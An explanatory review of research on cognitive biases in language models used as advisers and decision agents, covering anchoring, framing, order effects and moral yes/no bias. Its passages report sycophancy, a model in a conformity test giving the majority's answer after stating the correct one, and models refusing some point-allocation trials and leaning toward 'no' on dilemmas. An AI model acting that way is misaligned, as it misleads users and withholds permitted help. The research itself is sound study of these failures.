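# Consequences of cognitive biases in language models that advise people and make decisions

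## Models as advisers and decision-makers, and how their biases are measured

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and writes new text in reply to a request, or prompt. People ask these models for medical, legal, financial and hiring advice, and companies have begun to connect them to software that carries out the models' decisions. The models' answers sometimes shift with irrelevant features of the prompt, such as a number mentioned in passing, the order of a list, or whether a risk is worded as deaths or survivals. Psychologists call such a shift a cognitive bias when it is systematic, meaning that it goes in the same direction across many cases. The term comes from research on people, and when applied to models it describes only their behaviour, without implying any inner experience.

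A model works as an adviser when it gives a recommendation to a person, who then decides. In January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for therapy. He put its answers into his ruling but decided the case himself. A model works as a decision agent when software acts on its output without a person deciding each case. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, choosing the stock and setting the prices.

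When a model advises a judge, the judge may notice that a suggested figure looks odd, or may share the model's bias and make it worse. When a model sets a shop's prices, they take effect without that check. The difference between the two roles is smaller than it looks, though, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias. If a judge signs whatever the model suggests, the model is in practice making the decision.

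### The biases and the experiments behind them

In anchoring, a judgment shifts toward a number or suggestion seen earlier. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who founded this line of research, showed it in 1974 with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people who had watched the wheel stop to estimate the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median guess was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

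A framing effect is a change in judgment when the same facts are described differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, people chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme would "save" 200 for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. A second group read that 400 would die under this programme, and 22% chose it. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Kahneman and Tversky proposed it in 1979 to explain choices between hypothetical gambles. In their 1992 experiment, participants took an even-chance bet only if the possible gain was at least about twice the possible loss.

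An order effect occurs when a judgment depends on the order in which the same information is presented. In 1946, Solomon Asch read listeners a list of a stranger's traits, and those who heard it run from "intelligent" to "envious" formed a better impression than those who heard it in reverse. When a model chooses among listed options, this effect is called position bias. Recency bias is giving extra weight to the latest item read or the latest event, such as last month's returns. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell found it in 1959 using a rearranged trial transcript. People who heard the two sides a week apart and judged immediately after the second tended to favor the second side.

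The halo effect occurs when one favourable trait raises the rating of unrelated traits. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after he saw that army officers' ratings of their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character rose and fell together more than he thought separate traits could. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits a view already held. In 1960, Peter Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many proposed only triples that fitted their first guess. Models also show sycophancy, shifting their answers toward what the user appears to believe.

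### Testing a model with paired vignettes

Researchers test models for these biases much as psychologists test people, using vignettes, which are short written cases in which they change one feature and hold everything else fixed. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an irrelevant number affects the sentences a model recommends. She describes a burglary and asks how many months the defendant should serve. In one version, a caller who knows nothing about the case asks whether the sentence will be more than 10 months. In the other, the caller asks whether it will be more than 50. She sends each version to the model many times, in a new conversation each time, and compares the two sets of answers.

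The first difficulty in measuring a bias is changing only one thing in the prompt. Deleting a number, for example, also shortens the text, and a model may react to that. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) opened each question with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine that stopped on a certain number. Their control version replaced the number with a string of X's of the same length in the model's input.

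Repeating each question matters because a model normally picks its words partly at random. It might give the same burglar 20 months on one run and 30 on the next, so a single pair of answers can't establish a bias. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, ran each version of each question 100 times and used a t-test to check whether the gap between two sets of answers was larger than chance would produce. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, instead set the randomness to zero. That makes a result easy to reproduce, but it can't show how often users on ordinary settings would see the bias.

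The answer format can also create or hide a bias. Owusu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, shuffled the options 20 times and averaged the results, so that a tendency to pick the letter A would not be mistaken for anchoring. Low anchors lowered and high anchors raised one instruction-tuned Qwen model's estimates on 66% of the questions when there were nine options, but on only 2% when there were two.

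Researchers can count changes in yes-or-no recommendations in two ways. A category change is any move between yes, no and uncertain, while a direct reversal is a move between yes and no. If 20 out of 100 answers change category and 5 of those switch between yes and no, the rates are 20% and 5%. Both rates are hard to interpret unless researchers also measure how often answers change when they run the identical text twice.

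For numerical answers, the natural measure is the signed shift, which is the average answer with the feature suspected of causing bias minus the average without it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate. In one version, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. They scaled the difference between the answers to run from −1 to 1, with positive scores for shifts in the direction that the human bias predicts. The sign is worth keeping, but opposite shifts cancel, so a model whose answers rise in half the cases and fall equally in the other half averages zero and looks unbiased.

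Anchoring has its own measure, the anchoring index, which divides the difference in estimates by the difference in anchors. Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced it in 1995 with median estimates, which extreme answers distort less. The same calculation works with means, the averages that the signed shift already uses:

anchoring index = (mean estimate after high anchor − mean estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

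If the burglary case yields a mean recommendation of 22 months after the 10-month call and 34 months after the 50-month call, the index is (34 − 22) / (50 − 10) = 0.3, meaning the recommendation moved by three tenths of the distance between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the recommendation moved by the full distance.

Huang, Bie and colleagues put the usual human range of the anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6. They calculated the index from medians, as Jacowitz and Kahneman had, and took its absolute value, so a model that moved away from the anchor scored the same as one that moved toward it. They counted a question as anchored only if the t-test was significant and the index was above 0.4. By that rule, the invented burglary case shows no anchoring, although a defendant would serve an extra year because of a phone call. A threshold that works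 for comparing models can be far too lenient when a model's decisions affect people.

### How widespread the biases are

The broadest survey is *The Bias is in the Details* by Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025). They worked with psychologists to write 220 decision scenarios covering eight biases, made 25 versions of each with different names and numbers, and presented every version at five levels of detail. Testing 45 models produced 2.8 million responses. The share of answers consistent with the bias being tested ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model.

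The differences between biases are as large as those between models. The table turns the published resistance scores into shares of biased answers.

| Bias | Example of a biased answer | Average share | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Guessing a person's job from their clothes | 53% | 28–73% |
| Framing | Preferring a surgeon with "83% success" to one with "11% mortality" | 47% | 6–87% |
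| Overattribution | Taking a candidate's irritable mood for their character | 43% | 11–70% |
| Prospect theory (loss aversion) | Refusing a better bet because it includes a small possible loss | 40% | 19–67% |
| Interpretation | Reading ambiguous laughter as friendly or hostile | 39% | 13–79% |
| Anchoring | Estimating Florida's population from an unrelated traffic figure | 37% | 19–51% |
| Availability | Judging flying unsafe after a friend's bad flight | 17% | 2–51% |
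| Confirmation | Asking for flu medicine because flu was the first guess | 12% | 0–60% |

Larger models are less biased, up to a point. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the biased share falls from 57.3% at 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to 38.9% at 7 billion and 30.6% at both 32 and 72 billion. Knipper and colleagues also report a reduction for models above 32 billion parameters, but they describe it once as a reduction "in 39.5% of cases" and once as a reduction of up to 39.5%, so the figure is best left aside. In their regressions, size accounts for about 20% of the variation in interpretation bias, 12% in framing and 2% in anchoring, which suggests it plays a modest role. More detailed prompts lowered most biases a little, but the biased share for overattribution rose from 33% with the barest prompt to 48% at the middle level of detail.

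These percentages need careful reading because Knipper and colleagues did not use a control version. They counted how often a model gave the answer they had marked as biased, even if it would have given that answer without the cue or had picked it at random. That probably inflates the rates of the smallest models. However, they counted answers unrelated to any option as resistance. Some of the marked answers are also open to dispute, since a cautious person may reasonably turn down a gamble. The ranking of biases and the trend with model size are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and several generations have followed.

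Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested for order bias, which was not among the eight biases, by showing three models the same two items in both orders. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, and in 56% and 66% for two larger open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, so larger size did not reduce the bias here. On survey-style questions with several options, all three models picked the first option 77 to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance.

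### Where the biases come from

Developers build a chat model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller set of instructions and good answers. Earlier studies had found stronger biases after fine-tuning than before, so the instruction data seemed the likely cause of the increase.

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from its instruction data. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own and each other's instruction sets, three times on each set with different random starting points, and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. On a measure of how cleanly groups separate, where 1 is perfect, grouping the models' bias profiles by pretrained parent scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping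 0.014. Grouping by parent clearly gave the best separation, though 0.104 is weak in absolute terms. Changing the random starting point also changed individual scores, sometimes from near zero to much higher, so a bias score from a single training run is weak evidence for a claim about a training method.

OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining text, so the swap cannot separate their effects. A repeat with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are much more alike in design, gave the same grouping, making architecture a less likely explanation. What in the pretraining causes the biases remains unknown. The experiment did not test the natural explanation that models pick up human habits of judgment from human writing.

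Other studies have looked for anchoring inside the finished model. Using ten questions, Huang, Bie and colleagues disrupted the processing of a prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, restored the model's internal values piece by piece, and measured how far each piece brought the original answer back. The anchor mattered mainly in the early layers, the first steps of the computation. Owusu and colleagues used 100 questions to trace connections between components in four models, and found early layers prominent in the Llama models but middle and late ones in the Qwen models. About two thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high anchors. Fine-tuning changed which connections mattered most but not their general depth, which fits the finding that pretraining sets the broad pattern. A repair made before fine-tuning may therefore not survive it.

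Attempts to remove bias directly from models have had limited success. Huang, Zhang and colleagues computed a "bias direction" in two models' internal values and subtracted it as the models answered. The models' bias scores fell by 26 to 32%. But subtracting a random direction worked almost as well, with a gap of only 1.6 points, so much of the reduction may come simply from disturbing the model.

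Step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, helps with some biases more than others. Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning models were much less affected by framing than other models, but they found no detectable difference for anchoring. On the anchoring questions of Huang, Bie and colleagues, the two reasoning models had the lowest rates, with 22% of questions anchored for Qwen3 and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-4o, which does not reason this way, was close behind at 27%. The weakest model reached 61%. The same team then prompted two ordinary models to set a standard for a good answer before answering. The anchoring rate fell from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose slightly from 40.0% to 40.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. A plain request to think carefully raised both rates slightly, to 36.8% and 43.0%.

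## When a changed answer counts as an error

A researcher who sees a model answer two versions of a case differently, and calls the model biased, relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The two versions are equivalent for the decision.
2. The answers differ.
3. They differ by more than repeated answers to a single version do.
4. The change is not a reasonable inference from the wording.

The charge of bias fails if any of its premises is false. The equivalence premise is about the facts the two versions state, while the inference premise is about what a sensible reader could infer from how those facts are worded.

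### Equivalence, difference and noise

Two versions of a question can look equivalent when they are not. In one framing item, Knipper and colleagues treat it as biased to prefer a surgeon with "83% success" to one with "11% mortality". If success means survival, the second surgeon is better, since 89% of his patients live. But some of the first surgeon's failures may be patients who survived with an unrepaired knee, so he may have lost far fewer than 11%. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem is similarly incomplete, because it doesn't state what happens to the other 400 people under a programme that "saves 200". David Mandel reported in 2014 that many people take such a number to mean "at least 200", which would make the programme better than one under which 400 die. Equivalence also depends on the purpose of the decision. A defendant's prestige is irrelevant to damages that compensate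 a victim, but it may matter to damages meant to punish, since it is some indication of what the firm can afford.

A difference between answers matters only if it is large enough to affect somebody. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, set that size in advance at five percentage points for judgments of probability. The study covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort, and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. Of 45 planned tests, many of which compared two ways of asking for the answer, 11 confirmed a difference in a definite direction, and only one of those differences was clearly larger than five points. But a smaller difference can still affect somebody. If a doctor treats every patient whose estimate is above 50%, a shift from 49% to 52% decides whether a patient is treated.

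Noise can look like a large bias. The FrameBench-HPS benchmark includes a repeated-run control for this, but many experiments have none. In Jhang's anchoring test, Qwen3-8B had an average index of 0.95 after seeing a random number, which suggests that it nearly copied the number. But the 95% interval, from resampling the 50 questions, ran from about −0.2 to 2.2, so the data are also consistent with no anchoring. A few extreme answers could have produced the average.

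### Reasonable inference from the wording

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that many alleged biases fail on the inference premise. He defines a bias as a departure from a genuine standard of good reasoning, and he counts a model's behaviour as biased only if the same behaviour would be a bias in a person. Psychologists and philosophers have defended many apparent human biases as sensible responses to the information people had. Thorstad claims that these defences work at least as well for models.

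His anchoring example comes from a 2022 experiment by Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt on Codex and CodeGen, two models that write computer code. They inserted a function before each of 164 programming problems. The function began with up to eight lines of the correct solution and ended with plausible but wrong lines, such as a command to print a value that the program should have returned. The models solved fewer problems and more often included the wrong lines in their answers, which Jones and Steinhardt called anchoring.

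Thorstad has three objections. Jones and Steinhardt sometimes wrote as if the models started from the inserted code and adjusted away from it, but they offered no evidence of this. The inserted code was also relevant to the problem, and relying on relevant information is a bias only when the reliance is excessive, which they did not try to show. Finally, the models had learned mostly from helpful text, in which the code above a problem usually bears on it, so it was reasonable for them to treat this code as relevant too.

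The relevance objection is weaker for the versions in which the inserted function contained no lines of the correct solution. The prompt also included the problem's description and worked examples, so a careful programmer could have checked the wrong lines against them. Presuming that the inserted code is relevant may make copying it reasonable, but a company that uses such a model on faulty code still gets faulty code back.

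Thorstad's defence is stronger against a charge of availability bias, the habit of judging something common because examples come to mind easily. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs under five labels, one of which meant no interaction. They then replaced every medical term with "N/A" and expected an unbiased model to choose each label 20% of the time. After the full training set, it chose "no interaction" 72% of the time. Thorstad replies that a reasoner who knows nothing about a case should fall back on how common each label is, and 85.2% of the cases in the data had no interaction. By that standard, the model relied too little on its training data. But after only 100 training examples, it chose "no interaction" 97.7% of the time, which is too high unless nearly all of those 100 were cases of no interaction.

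In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a post about an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2024) accepted that models had reproduced the human pattern on the disease problem and judged the effect undesirable.

Yet research on people offers a defence of framing effects. In 2003 Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson asked people to describe a four-ounce cup filled to the two-ounce line. Speakers tended to call it half full if it had been empty before, and half empty if it had been full. When describing the outcome of a medical treatment, they similarly chose between "25% die" and "75% survive" according to what they were comparing it with. Listeners who heard that a cup was half empty inferred that it used to be full. Psychologists use the term "information leakage" for cases like these, where a speaker's choice between logically equivalent statements carries information.

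A patient who hears a surgeon say "25% die" may therefore reasonably suspect that this is worse than usual. This defence works only if somebody chose the words with the case in mind. If a hospital form gives every risk as mortality, a patient can learn nothing about a particular operation from that wording. A hint also justifies only a limited shift, and the fifty-point drop in support for the certain programme on the disease problem seems large for a hint to justify. An experimenter could test the leakage account on a model by telling it that a coin flip had picked the wording. If the shift remained, an inference about the speaker could not explain it.

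### Evidence and random numbers

The same question arises when a prompt contains somebody's suggestion. A doctor's suggested diagnosis is evidence, and probability theory gives the weight it deserves. Suppose that 30% of patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia, and that the doctor suggests pneumonia for 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. After the suggestion, the probability of pneumonia is

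(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

A model that raises its estimate from 30% to 63% has made no error, but one that raises it to 95% has trusted the doctor too much. If the word "pneumonia" were chosen at random, it would be equally likely for patients with and without the disease, and the estimate should stay at 30%. The slot machine in the prompts of Owusu and colleagues is also a random source, so a model that follows it cannot justify its changed answer as a response to evidence.

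Jhang tested both kinds of source with the same numbers. The prompt for each of 50 factual questions included a figure equal to the true answer multiplied or divided by 1.5. One version attributed the figure to an unrelated random-number generator, and another to a "reliable reference source". Jhang calculated the anchoring index using logarithms, so that errors of equal proportion count equally. The last column gives the share of estimates on a small pilot set that showed the model already knew the answer.

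| Model | Index, random generator | Index, "reliable" source | Answers known unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.22 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | 0.01 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | 15% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored the random number but moved their answers almost halfway toward the same number when it came from a reference source. Averaging the two conditions would make each model look mildly anchored, although one would hope for this pattern from a careful reader. It did not make their answers accurate, because the "reliable" figure was always wrong. Gemini at high effort ignored both sources, which is also sensible for a model that can answer correctly without them. The intervals for the two open models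 are too wide to support any conclusion. Qwen3-8B appeared to favor the random generator over the reference source, but this is most likely noise. Jhang left the comparison between sources out of the planned tests and treats it as descriptive.

A second experiment by Jhang found a wider gap. The models read 32 everyday decisions between two options and estimated the probability that one of them was better for the person. Labeling an option as the current arrangement or the preselected default, and stating that the label was random, moved the average estimate by less than two points in every model. A recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances moved it by 50 to 72 points. Whether 72 points is too many depends on how good the adviser is, and the prompts did not include that information.

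Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues published the AnchorBench benchmark in August 2026. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across the different ways a number can enter a prompt. A benchmark that pools the two kinds of anchor gives a worse score to a model that changes its answer in response to good evidence.

### Recognition of textbook experiments

Even if all four premises hold, the result can mislead, because language models are trained on textbooks that describe these tests. If the disease problem was in its training data, a model may give the answer that psychology students learn to expect from people, yet show no framing effect in a real medical conversation. It may also have learned the correct answer to a famous puzzle but fail on an unfamiliar one.

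To separate these possibilities, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied whether the prompt named the psychological experiment or presented it as a routine task, and whether the content was the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. The invented version of the line-judging experiment, for instance, used strings of symbols in place of lines. Bose also varied a sentence that gave the model an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or neither, and ran every combination 20 times with 8 to 12 items.

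Five experiments ran to completion. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people give the same wrong answer to an easy question before the participant answers. The sunk-cost experiment tests whether someone will continue a failing project because of money already spent. The anchoring and framing experiments took their usual forms. In the fifth experiment, the model divided points between members of its own group and another group. The table shows four of the five experiments for gpt-oss-120b with no personality sentence.

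| Effect and measure | People | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (share following the wrong majority) | 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring (index) | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing (gap in choice of the certain option) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost (gap in choice to continue) | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

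Conformity appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. When gpt-oss-120b conformed, it stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer, so it had not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models almost never conformed, with or without the name. When the prompt named the experiment and also assigned an agreeable personality, the larger Llama model followed the majority 46% of the time on the textbook lines but 4% on the invented symbols, which suggests that it remembered that particular experiment. Bose leaves open whether naming an experiment makes the model recognise it or simply works as an instruction. Giving a task the wrong name would help distinguish these explanations, but Bose has not yet run that test.

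The framing effect also appeared only with the name, but it was larger on invented content, so the model was not simply recalling the textbook percentages. It may still have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show. Without the name, the model chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings, so a weak effect of wording could have been missed.

Anchoring depended on what the model had learned, not on the name. On general-knowledge questions the model gave the answer it had learned, and on invented quantities it more or less repeated the anchor. Bose points out that the anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it may be reasonable. Questions on which the model has partial knowledge would be a better test.

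No condition produced a sunk-cost effect. The gap was zero in nine of the twelve combinations and at most 0.02 in the other three. However, the cases stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, which makes the right choice easier to see than usual.

In the group experiment, the model refused to divide the points in 10% to 24% of trials without a personality sentence and in less than 5% of trials with one. Because refusals removed a different share of answers in each condition, it is hard to establish from any measure of favouritism that the answers differ. Bose nearly missed this because the software at first recorded the refusals as unreadable output.

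People who ask a model for advice do not name an experiment, so the columns where no experiment is named are the closest to ordinary use. The only bias that appears in those columns is anchoring on unknown quantities, whereas tests with famous puzzles suggest a wider set of biases. The evidence for this narrower result is thin, because four of the five experiments ran on one model and each comparison of textbook with invented content uses a single pair of scenarios.

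### A rational norm or human performance

Whether a model's changed answer counts as an error also depends on the standard of comparison. One standard is a rational norm, a rule that correct judgments obey whoever makes them, such as a law of probability. The other is how people do on the same task. Huang, Bie and colleagues used the human standard when they set their threshold for anchoring.

One of Jhang's cases shows how the standards differ. In it, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide, and keeps a list of every bird he has seen. He cannot be more likely to drive a truck and belong to a birdwatching club than to drive a truck, because everyone who does both drives a truck. People often judge the combination more likely when the added detail fits the description, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Pegah Imannezhad, Emmanuel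 Pothos and Andy Wills in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments made this error, compared with 58.5% of people's.

GPT-5 violated the rational norm in almost one judgment in five, but it did much better than people. A person who would otherwise guess the odds alone therefore benefits from its advice. When a decision agent combines thousands of such estimates, there is no human guess to improve on, and the estimates that violate the norm will be inconsistent with one another.

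## How gain and loss wording changes advice

An investment with a 60% chance of turning out well has a 40% chance of not turning out well, and advice about it should not depend on which figure a person quotes. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether models follow this norm when the stakes are high. Their benchmark, FrameBench-HPS, contains 240 invented scenarios in which someone is weighing a serious step, such as starting a treatment or signing a settlement. Healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights each account for 60 scenarios.

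GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios, and the researchers chose and revised a final set from these. They wrote each scenario in the final set with four different chances of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and worded each chance as a gain, as a loss and neutrally, for a total of 2,880 prompts. Two reviewers checked that the gain and loss versions described the same decision and that neither made the consequences sound more severe.

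### One investment in two wordings

In one scenario, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives the investment a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, while the loss version gives it a 40% chance of not having one. Both end with "What should I do?" The model must answer yes, no or uncertain, explain briefly, and rate things such as the plan's risk and its own confidence from 1 to 5.

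These two versions are equivalent because their figures describe one event and add up to 100%, unlike "83% success" and "11% mortality". Both also omit how much the person could gain or lose, so a model that treats the information as insufficient in one version should do the same in the other. Answering "uncertain" to the gain version and "no" to the loss version would change the category of the answer but not directly reverse it.

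Information leakage could still justify some of the change, because the person asking chose the words and may have mentioned the 40% out of worry. Zhang and colleagues had no version with randomly chosen wording, so they cannot rule this out. All of their loss versions also contain the word "not", so a reaction to negation would look the same as a reaction to loss.

### Changes into and out of "uncertain"

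Seven models produced 6,644 complete sets of answers to gain, loss and neutral wordings. The recommendation changed category between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 sets (32.4%), and it reversed directly in 42 of all the sets (0.63%). One of the two answers was "uncertain" in 98.1% of the changes.

In 1,301 sets, the model answered "uncertain" to the gain version and "no" to the loss version. In another 681, it went from "yes" to "uncertain". In both cases, mentioning the chance of failure made the advice less favourable to the plan. Based on the published counts, only 129 changes involving "uncertain" went the opposite way. Chance alone would have moved answers about equally in both directions, so this shift is a bias.

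| Model | Category change | Direct reversal | Risk score, loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini raises the average considerably, and the other six models average about 27%. GPT-5 changed category more often than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger model is not necessarily more consistent. The benchmark has equal numbers of scenarios from the four domains, but Zhang and colleagues report only pooled results, so it is unknown whether patients are more exposed to the effect than investors.

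The wording mattered most when the odds were poor. At a 20% chance of a good outcome, models scored the plan's risk 0.54 points higher under loss wording. The gap was 0.29 points at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. The models' confidence scores were also 0.79 points higher under loss wording at 20%, but 0.14 points lower at 80%. A person considering a plan that will probably fail is thus more likely to get a mild assessment if they state the chance of success rather than the chance of failure.

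To find out whether people would notice the difference, three raters with computer-science backgrounds read 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model or wording had produced them. On scales from 1 to 5, they judged that answers to loss wording made the plan sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and steered the person more directly, whether for or against the plan (3.55 against 3.23). They found no clear difference in how certain the answers sounded, although the models' confidence scores were 0.35 points higher on average under loss wording. The raters agreed only moderately, and a shift of 0.3 on a five-point scale is modest.

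### Repeated runs and a standard form

Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt once in the main experiment, so part of the 32.4% is noise. To measure the noise, they gave three of the models 32 scenarios rewritten as ordinary conversation and ran every prompt three times. Two runs of the same text gave different recommendations in 7.1% of comparisons, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. Two runs with opposite wordings did so in 34.3%, so the wording accounts for roughly 27 percentage points.

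Results for individual models were less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed category in 14.1% of the conversational pairs, less than half its rate in the main experiment, while the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 22.8% to 32.0%. The smaller set of scenarios may explain some of this, but the instability is a reason not to choose an adviser by its rank in the table.

The researchers then tried two remedies on the same 32 scenarios. One replaced the probability sentence with a standard sentence giving both figures, for example a 60% probability that the plan will lead to a positive outcome and a 40% probability that it will not. Category changes fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the gap in risk scores disappeared. The replacement makes the gain and loss versions identical, and the remaining 6.7% is about the rate at which the models' answers change when the same text is repeated. The result confirms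 that the probability sentence caused the changes, but it does not show that a model can give the same advice when the wording differs.

The other remedy tests that ability better because it left the wording alone and added an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively. Category changes fell only to 22.8%, so two thirds of them remained.

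The standard sentence is still useful because software could rewrite a user's message before the model reads it, and a person can give both figures. It works only when the second figure follows from the first, so it doesn't work for cases like the surgeon's "83% success".

### How much the change matters

A person who asks about the startup will almost never get "yes" with one wording and "no" with the other. The wording mainly affects whether the model gives a firm answer or says "uncertain". This can look like a small harm, because "uncertain" leaves the decision with the person, who can ask further questions, and because most of the scenarios lack the facts that would make any one answer correct. When the odds are poor, the firm "no" that loss wording tends to produce may even be the better advice.

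The harm grows when many people use the same wording. If a clinic's letters always quote failure rates, a chatbot's advice will push all the patients who copy those rates into it toward refusing treatment. FrameBench-HPS does not test whether patients would actually refuse.

The effect of wording is easier to calculate for a decision agent, because software has to do something with "uncertain". The published counts imply that the wording would decide between approval and refusal in 11 to 13% of cases if the software treats "uncertain" as a refusal, and in 20 to 22% if it treats "uncertain" as approval. The harm is therefore large for automated decisions. The much lower figure of 0.63% applies only if the software sends every "uncertain" answer to a person.

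These figures come from short synthetic scenarios, and a real user would usually give more detail or answer the model's questions. The forced format also reduces a hedged explanation to one word, so a slight change of emphasis can change the answer's category. The models are not the latest, since GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has had successors, including the Sonnet 5.5 that Jhang tested. But the prompts do not name a psychological experiment, so the naming that produced Bose's framing effect cannot explain these results.

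### Moral questions and the pull toward "no"

Wording can also change advice when no probabilities are involved. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. In the first of their four studies, 285 people answered 22 cases, and two later studies repeated the comparison with 474 and 491 people. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

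Suppose someone is on an important call when their roommate needs help. They could ask an adviser whether to leave the call or whether to stay on it, and answering "no" to both would be a contradiction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that most of the models tested on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit leaned toward "no" in this way. Reversing the question moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, about two to seven times as much.

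The models also had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. According to 404 Media, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Many moral theories treat causing harm as worse than allowing it, which could justify a preference for inaction but not the contradictory answers about the call, since those two questions concern the same choice.

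In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of both biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. Only the chatbot version had them, not the version with pretraining alone or one that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Training for chatbot use therefore seems to be responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the finding of Itzhak and colleagues that pretraining sets the general pattern of a model's biases. Both findings can be true if a few biases enter later, but the evidence that they do comes from one model family.

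*Acquiescence Bias* results point the same way. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pull toward "no" whether that word meant agreement or disagreement, again in models that newer ones have replaced. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas, collecting 1.35 million answers. He separated a pull toward a word from a pull toward a place in the list of options. The gap in the formulas below is the share of answers endorsing a course of action when endorsement requires "yes", minus the share when it requires "no":

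word pull = (gap with "yes" listed first + gap with "no" listed first) / 2

position pull = (gap with "yes" listed first − gap with "no" listed first) / 2

Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of −0.91 with "yes" first, close to the limit of −1. This gap combined a word pull of −0.70, toward "no", and a position pull of −0.21, toward the last option. These values imply that putting "no" first would have roughly halved the apparent bias, to a gap of −0.49.

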